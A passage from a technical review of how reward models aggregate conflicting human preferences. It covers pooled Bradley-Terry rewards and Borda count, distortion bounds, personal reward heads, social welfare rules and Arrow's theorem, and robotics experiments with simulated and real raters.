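The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens near the top. When a preference strengthens from 2 to 4 units, the chance that a rater chooses the preferred option rises only from 88% to 98%. Even if the minority valued B above A by 1,000 units, raters would still choose A in 53% of the comparisons.

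Asking more people the same question doesn't help. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 also produces a rate of 53.6%, and for those people A really is the better answer. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, choice rates alone cannot reliably identify the answer with the higher average value, even when there are only two answers. Asking each rater twice would separate the two populations. If repeated choices are independent, people in the divided population give the same answer both times in 86% of cases, against 50% in the uniform one. (Real people remember what they said, so a developer would have to ask about similar pairs instead.)

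Personal heads use this link between one rater's comparisons. If the heads give reward differences of +2 and −4, a developer who averages them across raters gets −0.4 and picks B.

### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient with respect to each answer's reward r(y) is zero, which means that

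average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. This holds when data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough to assign any reward to each answer.

An answer can lose under Borda count even if it beats every other answer head to head. Suppose raters make no mistakes, 60% rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 70% and the pooled reward ranks it first. If C is removed, A comes first. C might be a clumsier paraphrase of B, so the winner can depend on how many versions of B the language model generated. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers,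 although the designer must still decide which answers count as similar.

The majority in this example could also gain by lying. If its members report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Park and colleagues design payments that make honest reporting the best strategy for richer feedback, in which raters assign a probability to each answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, with error-free choices, the Borda count replaces each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers. A rater's choices can therefore show that an answer is their favourite but not that it is vital to them. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.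 Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Giving raters conflicting instructions can do the same damage as disagreement among them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons from Anthropic, where some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. They also tested a variant that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, which lets it detect conflict without data on who made each comparison. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of this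 distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to some rule for collective decisions. The comparison with voting is limited, though, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a practically endless range of answers that shifts during training.

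### Changing the loss: the sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much each rater counts in a pooled fit. They assume that rewards are linear in fixed features and that the feature differences x between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled weights then point in the direction of

average over raters h of v(w_h) · w_h, where v(w) is the average of σ′(w · x) over pairs

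Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which equals the variance of the rater's choice. Raters who choose consistently have a small v. With independent features of variance 1, a rater whose weight vector w has length 4 influences the result only 1.2 times as much as one whose vector has length 2. As the length of w grows further, v shrinks in inverse proportion, so their product, the rater's influence, levels off at about 1.3 times that of a rater with length 2. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences.

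The sign estimator minimises the number of comparisons that the reward ranks the wrong way round, instead of the cross-entropy loss. On each pair, this favours the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons. The resulting ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that equal deviations in either direction are equally common. They are not symmetric in the 60/40 example, where the majority deviates from the average of −0.4 by +2.4 and the minority by −3.6. Answer A wins 53.6% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator wrongly ranks it higher, as the pooled fit does.

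The sign estimator did better on less contrived data. Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 personas based on real people's survey answers and judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The sign estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. It disagreed with the true average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the pooled fit, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry condition. The method needs no record of who made each comparison, but its loss is hard to minimise exactly, and the bound on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons.

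### How large the loss can get

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β is the same for everybody and sets how reliably choices follow utilities.

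The 60/40 example fits this model with β = 4. The majority has utility 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the minority has utility 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

A worse case hides the best answer completely. Again with β = 4, suppose 9.4% of people have utility 1 for one special answer and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special answer and 0.05 for each of the others. Every pair of answers then splits the comparisons evenly, so the data contain no hint of which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.094, and that of every other answer is 0.045. By this kind of construction, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

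(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of picking an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Reliable raters make the worst case worse, since it is their wavering that reveals how strongly they feel.

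Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, reaches the lower bound. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other policy. This policy may pick among several answers at random. For a pooled reward, the upper bound in the table is the square of the lower bound. When β is large, the pooled reward's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the optimum.

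Those figures apply when the policy can choose any answer. In practice, developers also penalise the trained policy for straying from the original model. With this penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of a pooled reward can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The pooled reward fits those comparisons but wrongly scores the two answers the policy can actually choose between.

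If each rater makes several comparisons, the lower bound may not apply to a method that links comparisons by rater. This is another reason to record which rater made each comparison.

### What personal heads leave unsolved

Giving each rater a separate head doesn't give them equal influence on the trunk. Suppose 90 raters care only about feature 1 and 10 care only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. The squared singular values of their weight matrix are 90 and 10. If the embedding has one dimension, the best least-squares fit to the raters' weights keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2. Logistic loss favors the same choice, because keeping feature 2 would reduce predictions to chance for 90 raters instead of 10. The ten raters then end up with heads near zero, as if they had no preference, so a developer who inspects the heads won't find any sign of conflict.

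Feature 2 may be dropped even if the ten raters feel more strongly about it. Under least squares, it would be kept once their weights exceeded 3, because 10 × 3² = 90. But under the logistic loss, a head of zero adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, per comparison. If each rater makes one comparison, fitting the ten therefore reduces the total loss by at most 6.9. Fitting the other 90 reduces it by about 8.4 when feature differences follow a standard normal distribution. Real embeddings have more dimensions, so this tradeoff affects lower-ranked features. With d = 32, it determines which feature ranks 33rd and is dropped. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that, among reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, mixed preferences harmed larger models less.

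A restricted embedding can even make the learned rewards contradict a unanimous judgement. Suppose a fixed one-dimensional embedding gives answers P, Q and R the values 0, 1 and 10, and every rater ranks R first, P second and Q last. The comparisons with R raise each head's weight far more than the comparison between P and Q lowers it, so every weight becomes positive and every head ranks Q above P, although all the raters prefer P. Halpern and colleagues report a general theorem of this kind for pooled linear rewards that holds for a wide family of losses.

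Raters who supply more data also have more influence. The training loss adds up all comparisons, so someone who made 90 of them shapes the trunk about nine times as much as someone who made 10. Fifty raters who care about feature 1 and fifty who care about feature 2 can therefore recreate the 90-to-10 split if one group makes nine times as many comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that mixing datasets also implicitly weights each by its share of the data. A developer can divide each rater's loss by that rater's number of comparisons, but the trunk then becomes noisier, because ten answers from an occasional rater count as much as hundreds from a regular one.

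Even perfect heads leave open what a system that serves everybody should do.

### Five rules for combining the heads

We can add two compromise answers, C and D, to the 60/40 example. We assume for now that everyone's rewards are on the same scale, with a useless answer scoring zero.

| Answer | Value to each of the 60% | Value to each of the 40% | Mean | Value to the worse-off group | Geometric mean over raters |
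|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 4.6 | 5.74 | 4.6 | 5.66 |
| B | 4.5 | 8.6 | 6.14 | 4.5 | 5.83 |
| C | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.10 | 5.5 | 6.06 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

Maximising the mean selects B. The best-known defence of the mean is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Aouad and colleagues invoke. If individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. But the mean does not depend on how that sum is distributed, and B leaves the majority with its least favourite answer.

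Maximising the value to the worse-off group picks D. This rule does not depend on group size, so D would also win if the minority were 1% of the population.

The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. C ranks highest by this measure, which depends on proportional gains and losses. Moving from B to C raises the majority's value by 22% and lowers the minority's by 19%. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the measure's egalitarian tendency by comparing an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both answers have the same mean, but the first has a higher product.

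Majority voting picks A, which 60% of people prefer to each alternative. The rule doesn't account for how much the minority loses. With three or more groups it may not produce a winner, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

A system can also sample in proportion, giving each answer as often as the share of people who like it best. Here it would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average value of 5.7 to the majority and 6.2 to the minority. Over many uses, this preserves the variety of what people want, which Halpern and colleagues consider valuable for creative work. But it leaves out compromises. Giving C 60% of the time and D 40% would keep the majority's average at 5.7 and raise the minority's to 6.6.

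### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on the worst-off rule. Like Park and colleagues' clustering method, it sorts raters into a few groups and fits a reward to each. In each round of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

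An impossibility result motivates the method. For a group that makes up a share η of the population, the gap between the best policy for that group and the policy trained on a pooled reward is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. Small, unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed loss. Whenever two groups' best policies differ, any single policy falls short for at least one of them, including the policy that the worst-off rule selects. A better combining rule therefore can't remove the shortfall for every group and only changes who bears it.

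In the experiments, a pooled reward did fail the minority. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% for the smaller group, which is worse than guessing, and rose from 67% to 72% for the larger group. GPT-4 also compared the trained policies' responses with the original language model's, judging from each group's point of view. Policies trained with the worst-off rule won 57.5% of comparisons for the majority and 60% for the minority, while the policy trained on a pooled reward from the 10:1 data won 55% and 45%. Because the test used only 50 prompts, the 15-point gap for the minority is stronger evidence of a real difference than the 2.5-point gap for the majority.

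In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted positive film reviews and another wanted short ones. Neither group cared about the other's concern, so a short, positive review satisfied both, whereas no single response can satisfy both sides when their values really conflict.

### Rewards without a common scale

The five-rule example relied on the assumption that one unit of reward means the same for everyone, which comparisons can't establish. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each rater's zero point is arbitrary, and the unit reflects only how consistently the rater chooses. Someone who answers carefully will therefore seem to care more than someone who answers in a hurry.

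This can change which option the average favours. Suppose the minority in the 60/40 example prefers B by only 2 units on the majority's scale but answers twice as consistently. The comparisons are the same as before, so the heads still have differences of +2 and −4, and their mean still favours B by 0.4. But the true average now favours A by 0.4.

Training also adds distortions. A penalty on large weights shrinks the heads of raters with few comparisons, so these raters count for less in the mean. Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on each of five sources of human comparisons and found that the models' rewards differed in both mean and spread on the same test data.

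A common remedy is to rescale each rater's rewards so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table uses these rescaled rewards for the four answers, and every rule except proportional sampling picks one answer.

| Rule | Depends on each rater's zero | Depends on each rater's unit | Original pick | Pick after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | yes | B | A |
| Worst-off group | yes | yes | D | C |
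| Nash product | yes | no | C | D |
| Majority | no | no | A | A |
| Sampling in proportion | no | no | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |

The pick changed under three of the five rules, even though no rater's preferences did. Rescaling amounts to a moral assumption that the gap between best and worst answers is the same size for everyone. The distortion bounds also need a common scale, which Gölz and colleagues supply by giving everyone the same β. Other conventions, such as measuring each rater's rewards relative to the original model's typical answer, fix the zero point of each rater's scale but not its unit.

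### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. Borda count violates the third condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B in the three-answer example.

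The theorem shows that rankings contain too little information for a rule with all these properties. It does not show, as is sometimes thought, that no acceptable way to combine preferences exists. As Park and colleagues note, the limits of rankings led theorists to work with numbers instead, and the mean of utilities on a common scale satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds if each person's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit. Rewards learned from comparisons also have arbitrary zeros and units until someone chooses a common scale. A developer who averages heads makes that choice, often without noticing, and the theorem then no longer applies.

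Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to systems that give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that takes as input which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or the group of coffee experts. With enough data, it achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though a very small group still requires a large sample.

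Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison from each person's ratings. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving a coffee at random and 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everybody. The one-policy methods raised average welfare above the random baseline but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups with some knowledge of the data, so the gain may be smaller for groups that a company picks in advance.

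### The case for pooling

Pooling loses nothing where people agree. If everyone ranks the answers in the same order, the Borda count gives that order too, even if some people feel more strongly than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking also matches the ranking by average utility when people disagree, provided that their deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Such disagreement doesn't systematically favour any answer. Brodkey and colleagues show that a group's distortion approaches 1, the ideal, when its members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give.

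The cap on each rater's influence, which caused the reversal, also protects the result from people who exaggerate. In a mean of heads, a few raters with very large weights can outvote everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooling also tends to favour compromise. If raters compare the four answers from the five-rule example at random under the Bradley-Terry model, C has the highest Borda count at 0.518, followed by D at 0.516, A at 0.487 and B at 0.480. A still ranks above B, which is the wrong order, but neither wins. Critics of Borda count object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

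The most practical argument for pooling is that it reduces variance. Suppose 100 raters each make 10 comparisons, and each rater's choices depend on the weight they give to a single feature. If two answers differ by 1 on that feature and the rater finds them nearly equally good, one comparison gives an estimate of the weight with variance 4, so an estimate from one rater's 10 comparisons has variance 0.4. The pooled estimate uses all 1,000 comparisons and has variance 0.004, but it leaves out each rater's deviation from the average. Personal estimates are therefore more accurate only if the raters' true weights have a variance above about 0.4, which is a standard deviation of 0.63. With 100 comparisons per rater, the threshold standard deviation falls to 0.2.

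Developers can compromise between a single pooled reward and a separate reward for each person by penalising personal deviations from a shared reward or by grouping similar raters. Both methods fit each person less closely but reduce noise. Aouad and colleagues saw this tradeoff when they applied the grouping step of MaxMin-RLHF to their 200 personas, with five comparisons from each sampled rater. Using two groups gave a better estimate of the average preference than a single pooled reward did, but using three or five made the estimate worse again.

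## Experiments with simulated raters: robot tasks

The bounds are too loose for a developer to work out from them how many raters or comparisons are enough. Experiments with simulated raters are more useful in practice, at least for the tasks they simulate. Robotics researchers have run several, using networks small enough to train from scratch many times.

### Pre-training on earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reused comparisons across tasks instead of across people. Their simulated robot arm did tasks such as opening doors and closing windows. They used a method called MAML to train one reward network on comparisons from ten tasks. MAML looks for starting weights that a few gradient steps can turn into a good model of any one task. For each new task, they adapted the whole network from those weights. With a twentieth of the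 comparisons, this generally worked as well on six new tasks as PEBBLE, an earlier method that starts from scratch.

PEBBLE needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, so even a twentieth of that is more than a thousand. Hejna and Sadigh consider about a hundred manageable for a person. When they tried their method with real people on four tasks, the program selected pairs of clips for which several copies of the reward model made conflicting predictions. People had trouble comparing them because the two clips often looked identical, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and mixed in more random ones. They also moved policies trained in simulation to a physical arm. The arm ended about 6 cm from goals it had not trained on, compared with 10 to 13 cm with PEBBLE. However, pre-training sometimes hindered learning. PEBBLE made fair progress at closing a door, probably by slamming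 the arm into it, while the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first.

For the ten earlier tasks, a program answered the comparisons using rewards that designers had already written, so no human raters were needed. When people supply the training comparisons, the number is limited, and someone must decide how to divide the comparisons among raters.

### Ten raters, fifty raters or one

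Bobu and colleagues tested that division in two simulated environments. The simpler is a 5 × 5 grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each path runs between opposite corners in nine positions and ends with the robot's hand at some angle, so the input for a path is 19 numbers. Four features determine every rater's reward: the distance to each of the three objects and the size of the angle.

The other environment has a seven-jointed robot arm above a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. A path has 21 time steps of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 in all. The four features are how upright the hand is, its height above the table, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from the person. Positions in front of the person count as closer than positions to the side. In both environments, the network takes only the raw numbers as input, while a simulated rater's reward is a weighted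 sum of the four features. The rater always picks the path with the higher reward.

The multi-head design, which Bobu and colleagues call MultiPref, had either 10 or 50 simulated raters, numbers they chose to cover the reward space well. Its trunk output six numbers. Both versions used the same total number of comparisons, between 100 and 1,000, split equally among the raters. With 1,000 comparisons, each rater gave 100 in the 10-rater version and 20 in the 50-rater version.

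The experiments compared this design with four alternatives. The first was a trunk that learned from a single rater who gave all four features equal weight. The second was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, trained on the paths alone. The third was a random embedding from an untrained network. The fourth was SIRL, the researchers' own proposal, which learned from questions about which paths are similar. It received as many questions as the others had comparisons.

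To measure feature prediction error, Bobu and colleagues froze each embedding, fitted a linear formula to predict the four true features from it, and took the mean squared error on held-out paths. To measure usefulness for new users, they drew 20 new reward functions, gave the model between 10 and 190 comparisons from each, and recorded held-out accuracy.

In the grid world, ten raters gave a lower feature prediction error than one rater or fifty, and the fifty-rater embedding was worse than the random one. Accuracy on the new reward functions was about the same with one rater and ten, but not with fifty. In the arm task, all the preference-trained embeddings performed about the same as the random one with 100 comparisons, and even with 1,000, adding raters did not steadily improve the results. Across the experiments, the random embedding often beat the preference-trained ones. SIRL beat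 everything else on both measures once it had enough questions.

Bobu and colleagues suspect that the one-rater trunk overfitted to the only preference it was trained on. This is consistent with the theory, since a trunk can predict that rater perfectly by representing only the sum of the four features. They think the fifty-rater trunk had too little data per rater. They attribute the random embedding's strong results to spurious features in the trained trunks. If paths that pass near the laptop also tend to pass far from an obstacle, a trunk may represent one distance when the raters cared about the other, and it will still predict their comparisons. A new user who cares about the obstacle then starts with a distorted representation, whereas a random network has no particular bias to correct.

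The accuracy figures slightly overstate how good the preference-trained trunks are, because each new user's comparisons could change the trunk as well as the head, and part of the accuracy comes from those corrections.

### Why more raters can give a worse trunk

The grid-world result seems to contradict the theory, where more raters nearly always help. Much of the difference lies in what stays fixed. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, bound the extra error for a new user by a quantity of order

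(1/ν) · √[ (C_trunk + N · C_head) / (N · n) ] + √[ C_head / m ]

Here N raters give n comparisons each, the new user gives m, and ν measures how well the raters cover the features. Each C is the complexity of one part of the network, which grows roughly with the number of weights in that part.

If each extra rater brings another n comparisons, N · n grows and the trunk's term, C_trunk/(N · n), shrinks because there is more data to learn it from. In Bobu and colleagues' design, however, N · n never exceeds 1,000. Going from ten raters with 100 comparisons each to fifty with 20 each leaves the trunk's term unchanged and makes the heads' term, C_head/n, five times as large, so the forty extra raters can add only coverage.

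With four features, going from ten raters to fifty can't add much coverage. If raters' weights come from a normal distribution, the direction that ten raters cover least gets about a quarter of an equal share of their weight, and with fifty raters it gets about 60%. The increase from ten to fifty therefore improves ν by a factor of about 2.5, while the fivefold increase in the heads' share raises the error by at most √5, or about 2.2. Under the bound, then, fifty raters should do about as well as ten at worst, so the bound alone can't explain an embedding worse than a random one.

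If no rater gives more comparisons than a linear head has weights, almost any trunk can fit the data. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for a closely related model, in which everyone measures the distance between items in the same way and prefers the item closer to a personal ideal. If items have d dimensions and each person gives d or fewer comparisons, every possible distance measure fits the data. This holds even with infinitely many people and answers that give the exact strength of each preference, because each new person also adds an unknown ideal.

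For the same model, *One for All* (2022) finds that about d + d²/N comparisons per person are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. *Preference Completion* (2015) proves a similar minimum of about r comparisons per person for models in which r hidden factors explain everyone's scores. Wang and colleagues avoid the limit when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. They learn the distance measure within each group, which takes few answers per person, and then combine the results.

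In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) report experiments that happen to be relevant to this limit. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a trunk with seven outputs and linear heads on 10, 25 or 50 simulated raters.

| Total comparisons | Raters | Comparisons per rater | More than the 7 weights in a head? | Among the strongest baselines in most tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
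| 100 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | no | no |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | no | no |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | yes | yes |
| 300 | 25 | 12 | yes | yes |
| 300 | 50 | 6 | no | no |

The multi-head versions did well in exactly the cases where each rater gave more comparisons than a head has weights. Six cases don't establish a sharp threshold, especially since the two totals come from different experiments and a penalty on large weights constrains the heads. A trunk trained on one rater was also competitive at both totals, which weakens the case for the whole approach.

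The limit for linear heads doesn't fully explain the fifty-rater trunk's results in the grid world, because at the largest budget each rater gave 20 comparisons and the embedding had only six numbers. Flexible heads could explain them. The neural head that Bobu and colleagues used for new users has about 17,500 weights and can fit 20 comparisons with nearly any embedding. If the training heads were similar, the comparisons barely constrained the trunk. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) points out that the classic bounds for shared representations also depend on having enough data to fit each task's own part accurately.

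The result would probably change with the number of features. Ten raters can span four features, but in a task with forty, a trunk trained on ten raters would miss at least thirty directions, no matter how many comparisons each rater gave.

### Asking which paths are alike

SIRL avoids the choice between more raters and more data from each. A person sees three paths and picks the two that are most alike. If P and Q are the similar pair and R is the odd one out, the loss for that answer is

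max(0, D(P,Q) − D(P,R) + α) + max(0, D(P,Q) − D(Q,R) + α)

where D is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once P and Q are closer to each other than either is to R, by a margin of α. There are no heads to fit. Mara, who likes the mug high, and Tom, who likes it low, can agree that two high paths are alike, so answers from both train the same function. People can also notice a difference in a feature that they happen not to care about.

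SIRL needed a reasonable amount of data. In the arm task with 100 questions, its frozen embedding was of no use without autoencoder pretraining, and with pretraining it only matched the autoencoder. With 500 or more questions, SIRL outperformed the autoencoder. Pretraining helped SIRL in the grid world but hurt it in the arm task, where the autoencoder compressed the 2,037 correlated numbers poorly.

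The comparison with MultiPref somewhat favored SIRL. Picking one pair out of three can convey up to 1.6 bits, while choosing between two paths can convey at most 1. More importantly, the simulated rater judged similarity by distance in the four true features, so its answers described the features the embedding had to capture. Real people may judge similarity in other ways.

Bobu and colleagues also ran a study with ten people, most with technical backgrounds. Each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference comparisons about the robot arm, in a version of the task with two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The only baseline was a random embedding, which had been the best realistic baseline in simulation, so the study did not test separate heads on real people's preferences.

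An embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted the two features about twice as well as the random embedding. It also led to better predictions of each person's held-out preferences on average (p = 0.025), even when it was trained only on the other nine people's answers (p = 0.043). The difference was clearer when simulated preferences replaced the real ones (p < 0.001), which suggests that people's preference answers were noisy. The researchers report that the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Their test treats the two embeddings' scores as coming from separate groups, but the same ten people supplied both, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

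The researchers assigned each participant a scenario that largely determined their preferences, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high. They also explained the two features in advance, and they concede that this setup almost engineered what people attended to. Some participants misjudged three-dimensional paths on a flat screen. Others found it hard to decide which paths were alike when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. Someone who cares mostly about height may decide such cases by height, so their similarity answers would also depend on their personal weights. If that happens often, some of the conflicts that a shared embedding trained on similarity was meant to avoid will remain.

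A later robotics paper, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), uses the same kind of triplets to define how well a robot's image encoder matches a person's sense of which videos are similar.

### When the situation changes what matters

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues designed their own method for a problem that affects any trunk trained on preferences. The distance between a robot's hand and a stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. A person's concern for safety has not changed, but the importance of the feature has. They write the reward as

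r_h(s) = Σ_i w_h,i · ψ_i(φ_i(s), s)

where φ_i is a base feature such as distance from the stove, and the calibrated feature ψ_i adjusts it to the rest of the situation s.

Only the product of the personal weight w and the adjustment ψ affects a rater's choice, so a model learning from preference comparisons can confuse the two. Suppose Mara and Tom care equally about the stove, with weight 1, and that the feature's importance is proportional to the heat. Mara's comparisons mostly show the stove at 20% heat, and Tom's at 80%. A model that hasn't yet learned the effect of heat will give Mara a weight of about 0.2 and Tom about 0.8, as though they had different values. A robot using that model will then take too little care in Mara's kitchen when the stove heats up. With many comparisons at varied temperatures, the trunk could learn the effect of heat, and the estimated weights would be equal.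 Two or four comparisons per rater are unlikely to be enough.

The remedy is to ask people only in which of two states the robot keeps a better distance from the stove. Their answer doesn't depend on how much they value that distance relative to other things, so it trains only ψ. Ordinary comparisons then provide the data to fit a new user's weights.

In the simulations, the arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil, with three features for each object and ten held-out reward functions. After five comparisons from a new user, calibrated features predicted 75% to 86% of the remaining choices, while the best baseline predicted 65% to 75%. The gap reached 15 percentage points when the situation affected one feature and was between 4 and 9 points when it affected all three. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs about a tenth as many preference comparisons to match the baselines'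 accuracy. That figure counts only the new user's comparisons, since both approaches used the same number of pre-training questions.

Part of the advantage comes from information the designers supplied. They gave the method base features that people can name and, in the experiments with a single affected feature, also specified in advance which one it was. A trunk trained on preferences alone gets no such information.

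Another limit of the simulations is that every rater shared the same calibrated features, whereas in a study with 12 people, the way participants adjusted features was partly personal. They taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. Their average rating of the result, on a scale from 4 to 28, rose from 12.3 without calibration to 22.3 after 50 questions and 22.7 after 100. But only six described the same general rule for sharp utensils, and only seven did for the stove. One wanted the robot half a countertop away from any stove that was on, however hot, and another made an exception for spatulas.

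### A trunk without preference labels, and heads for clusters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train the trunk without any preference labels. Their method, PREC, then fits one head to each cluster of users. They avoid fully personal models for a practical reason. A company that sells powered exoskeletons, for example, has to validate its software, and validating a separate controller for every customer would be very expensive.

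PREC first trains an encoder on everyone's recorded movements. The encoder learns to turn the robot's current state and action into 128 numbers that can be used to predict how the state will change in the next step. Kim and colleagues then freeze the encoder and start with a chosen number of heads. Users label single clips as good or bad rather than comparing clips. Each user is assigned to the head that best explains their labels, each head is retrained on its own users, and the two steps are repeated. Users assigned to other heads still count with a weight of 5%, so that a head with few users doesn't overfit.

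The experiments used four simulated walking or running tasks, each with 30 scripted users as raters. Each user weighted three features, which for the one-legged hopper were energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait. The weights were never negative and added up to 1, and a user called a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Each user gave 50 or 100 labels.

With 50 labels per user, PREC grouped people well. Kim and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people's true weights are close to those of others in their cluster and far from everyone else's. For five clusters, PREC scored 0.54, and the best rival method scored 0.27 even though it had access to the true features. For two clusters, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, so PREC's advantage is in making finer distinctions. The rival methods estimated each user's preferences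 separately before grouping the estimates, which is unreliable with so few labels.

Kim and colleagues then trained a policy for each cluster and scored it by each user's true preferences. On the hopper, with between 10 and 50 labels per user, PREC clearly beat both individual models and a single pooled one. Individual models improved steadily with more data and had the highest average welfare at 500 labels per user. This reflects the tradeoff between variance and fit, which favours pooling when data are scarce. The pooled model served the worst-off 30% of users about as well as any other method when labels were few, but much worse as the number grew from 100 to 500. Fitting the combined labels more closely evidently made it less suitable for people with unusual preferences. PREC largely kept its advantage in sparse data when the experimenters added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

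Most of the method's gain comes from the label-free encoder, and the 5% weighting helps only when the encoder has had its special training. Averaged over the four tasks, users' mean utility was 0.652 with the full method, 0.631 without the weighting, 0.589 without the encoder training and 0.590 without either. Kim and colleagues describe the version without either component as the weakest, but on the hopper it scored 0.680, above the 0.643 of the version that lacked only the encoder training.

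These results support learning the trunk from unlabelled data when each person gives few labels, but they are only indirect evidence about a trunk with one head per rater, because no baseline had that design. The individual models shared nothing with each other. The closest baseline was a single network that received a learned vector for each user as an extra input, and PREC did better with three or five clusters. An encoder that learns to predict motion may also omit things that people care about but that don't affect motion, such as whether a mug is its owner's favourite. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the scripted users' three features all describe movement.

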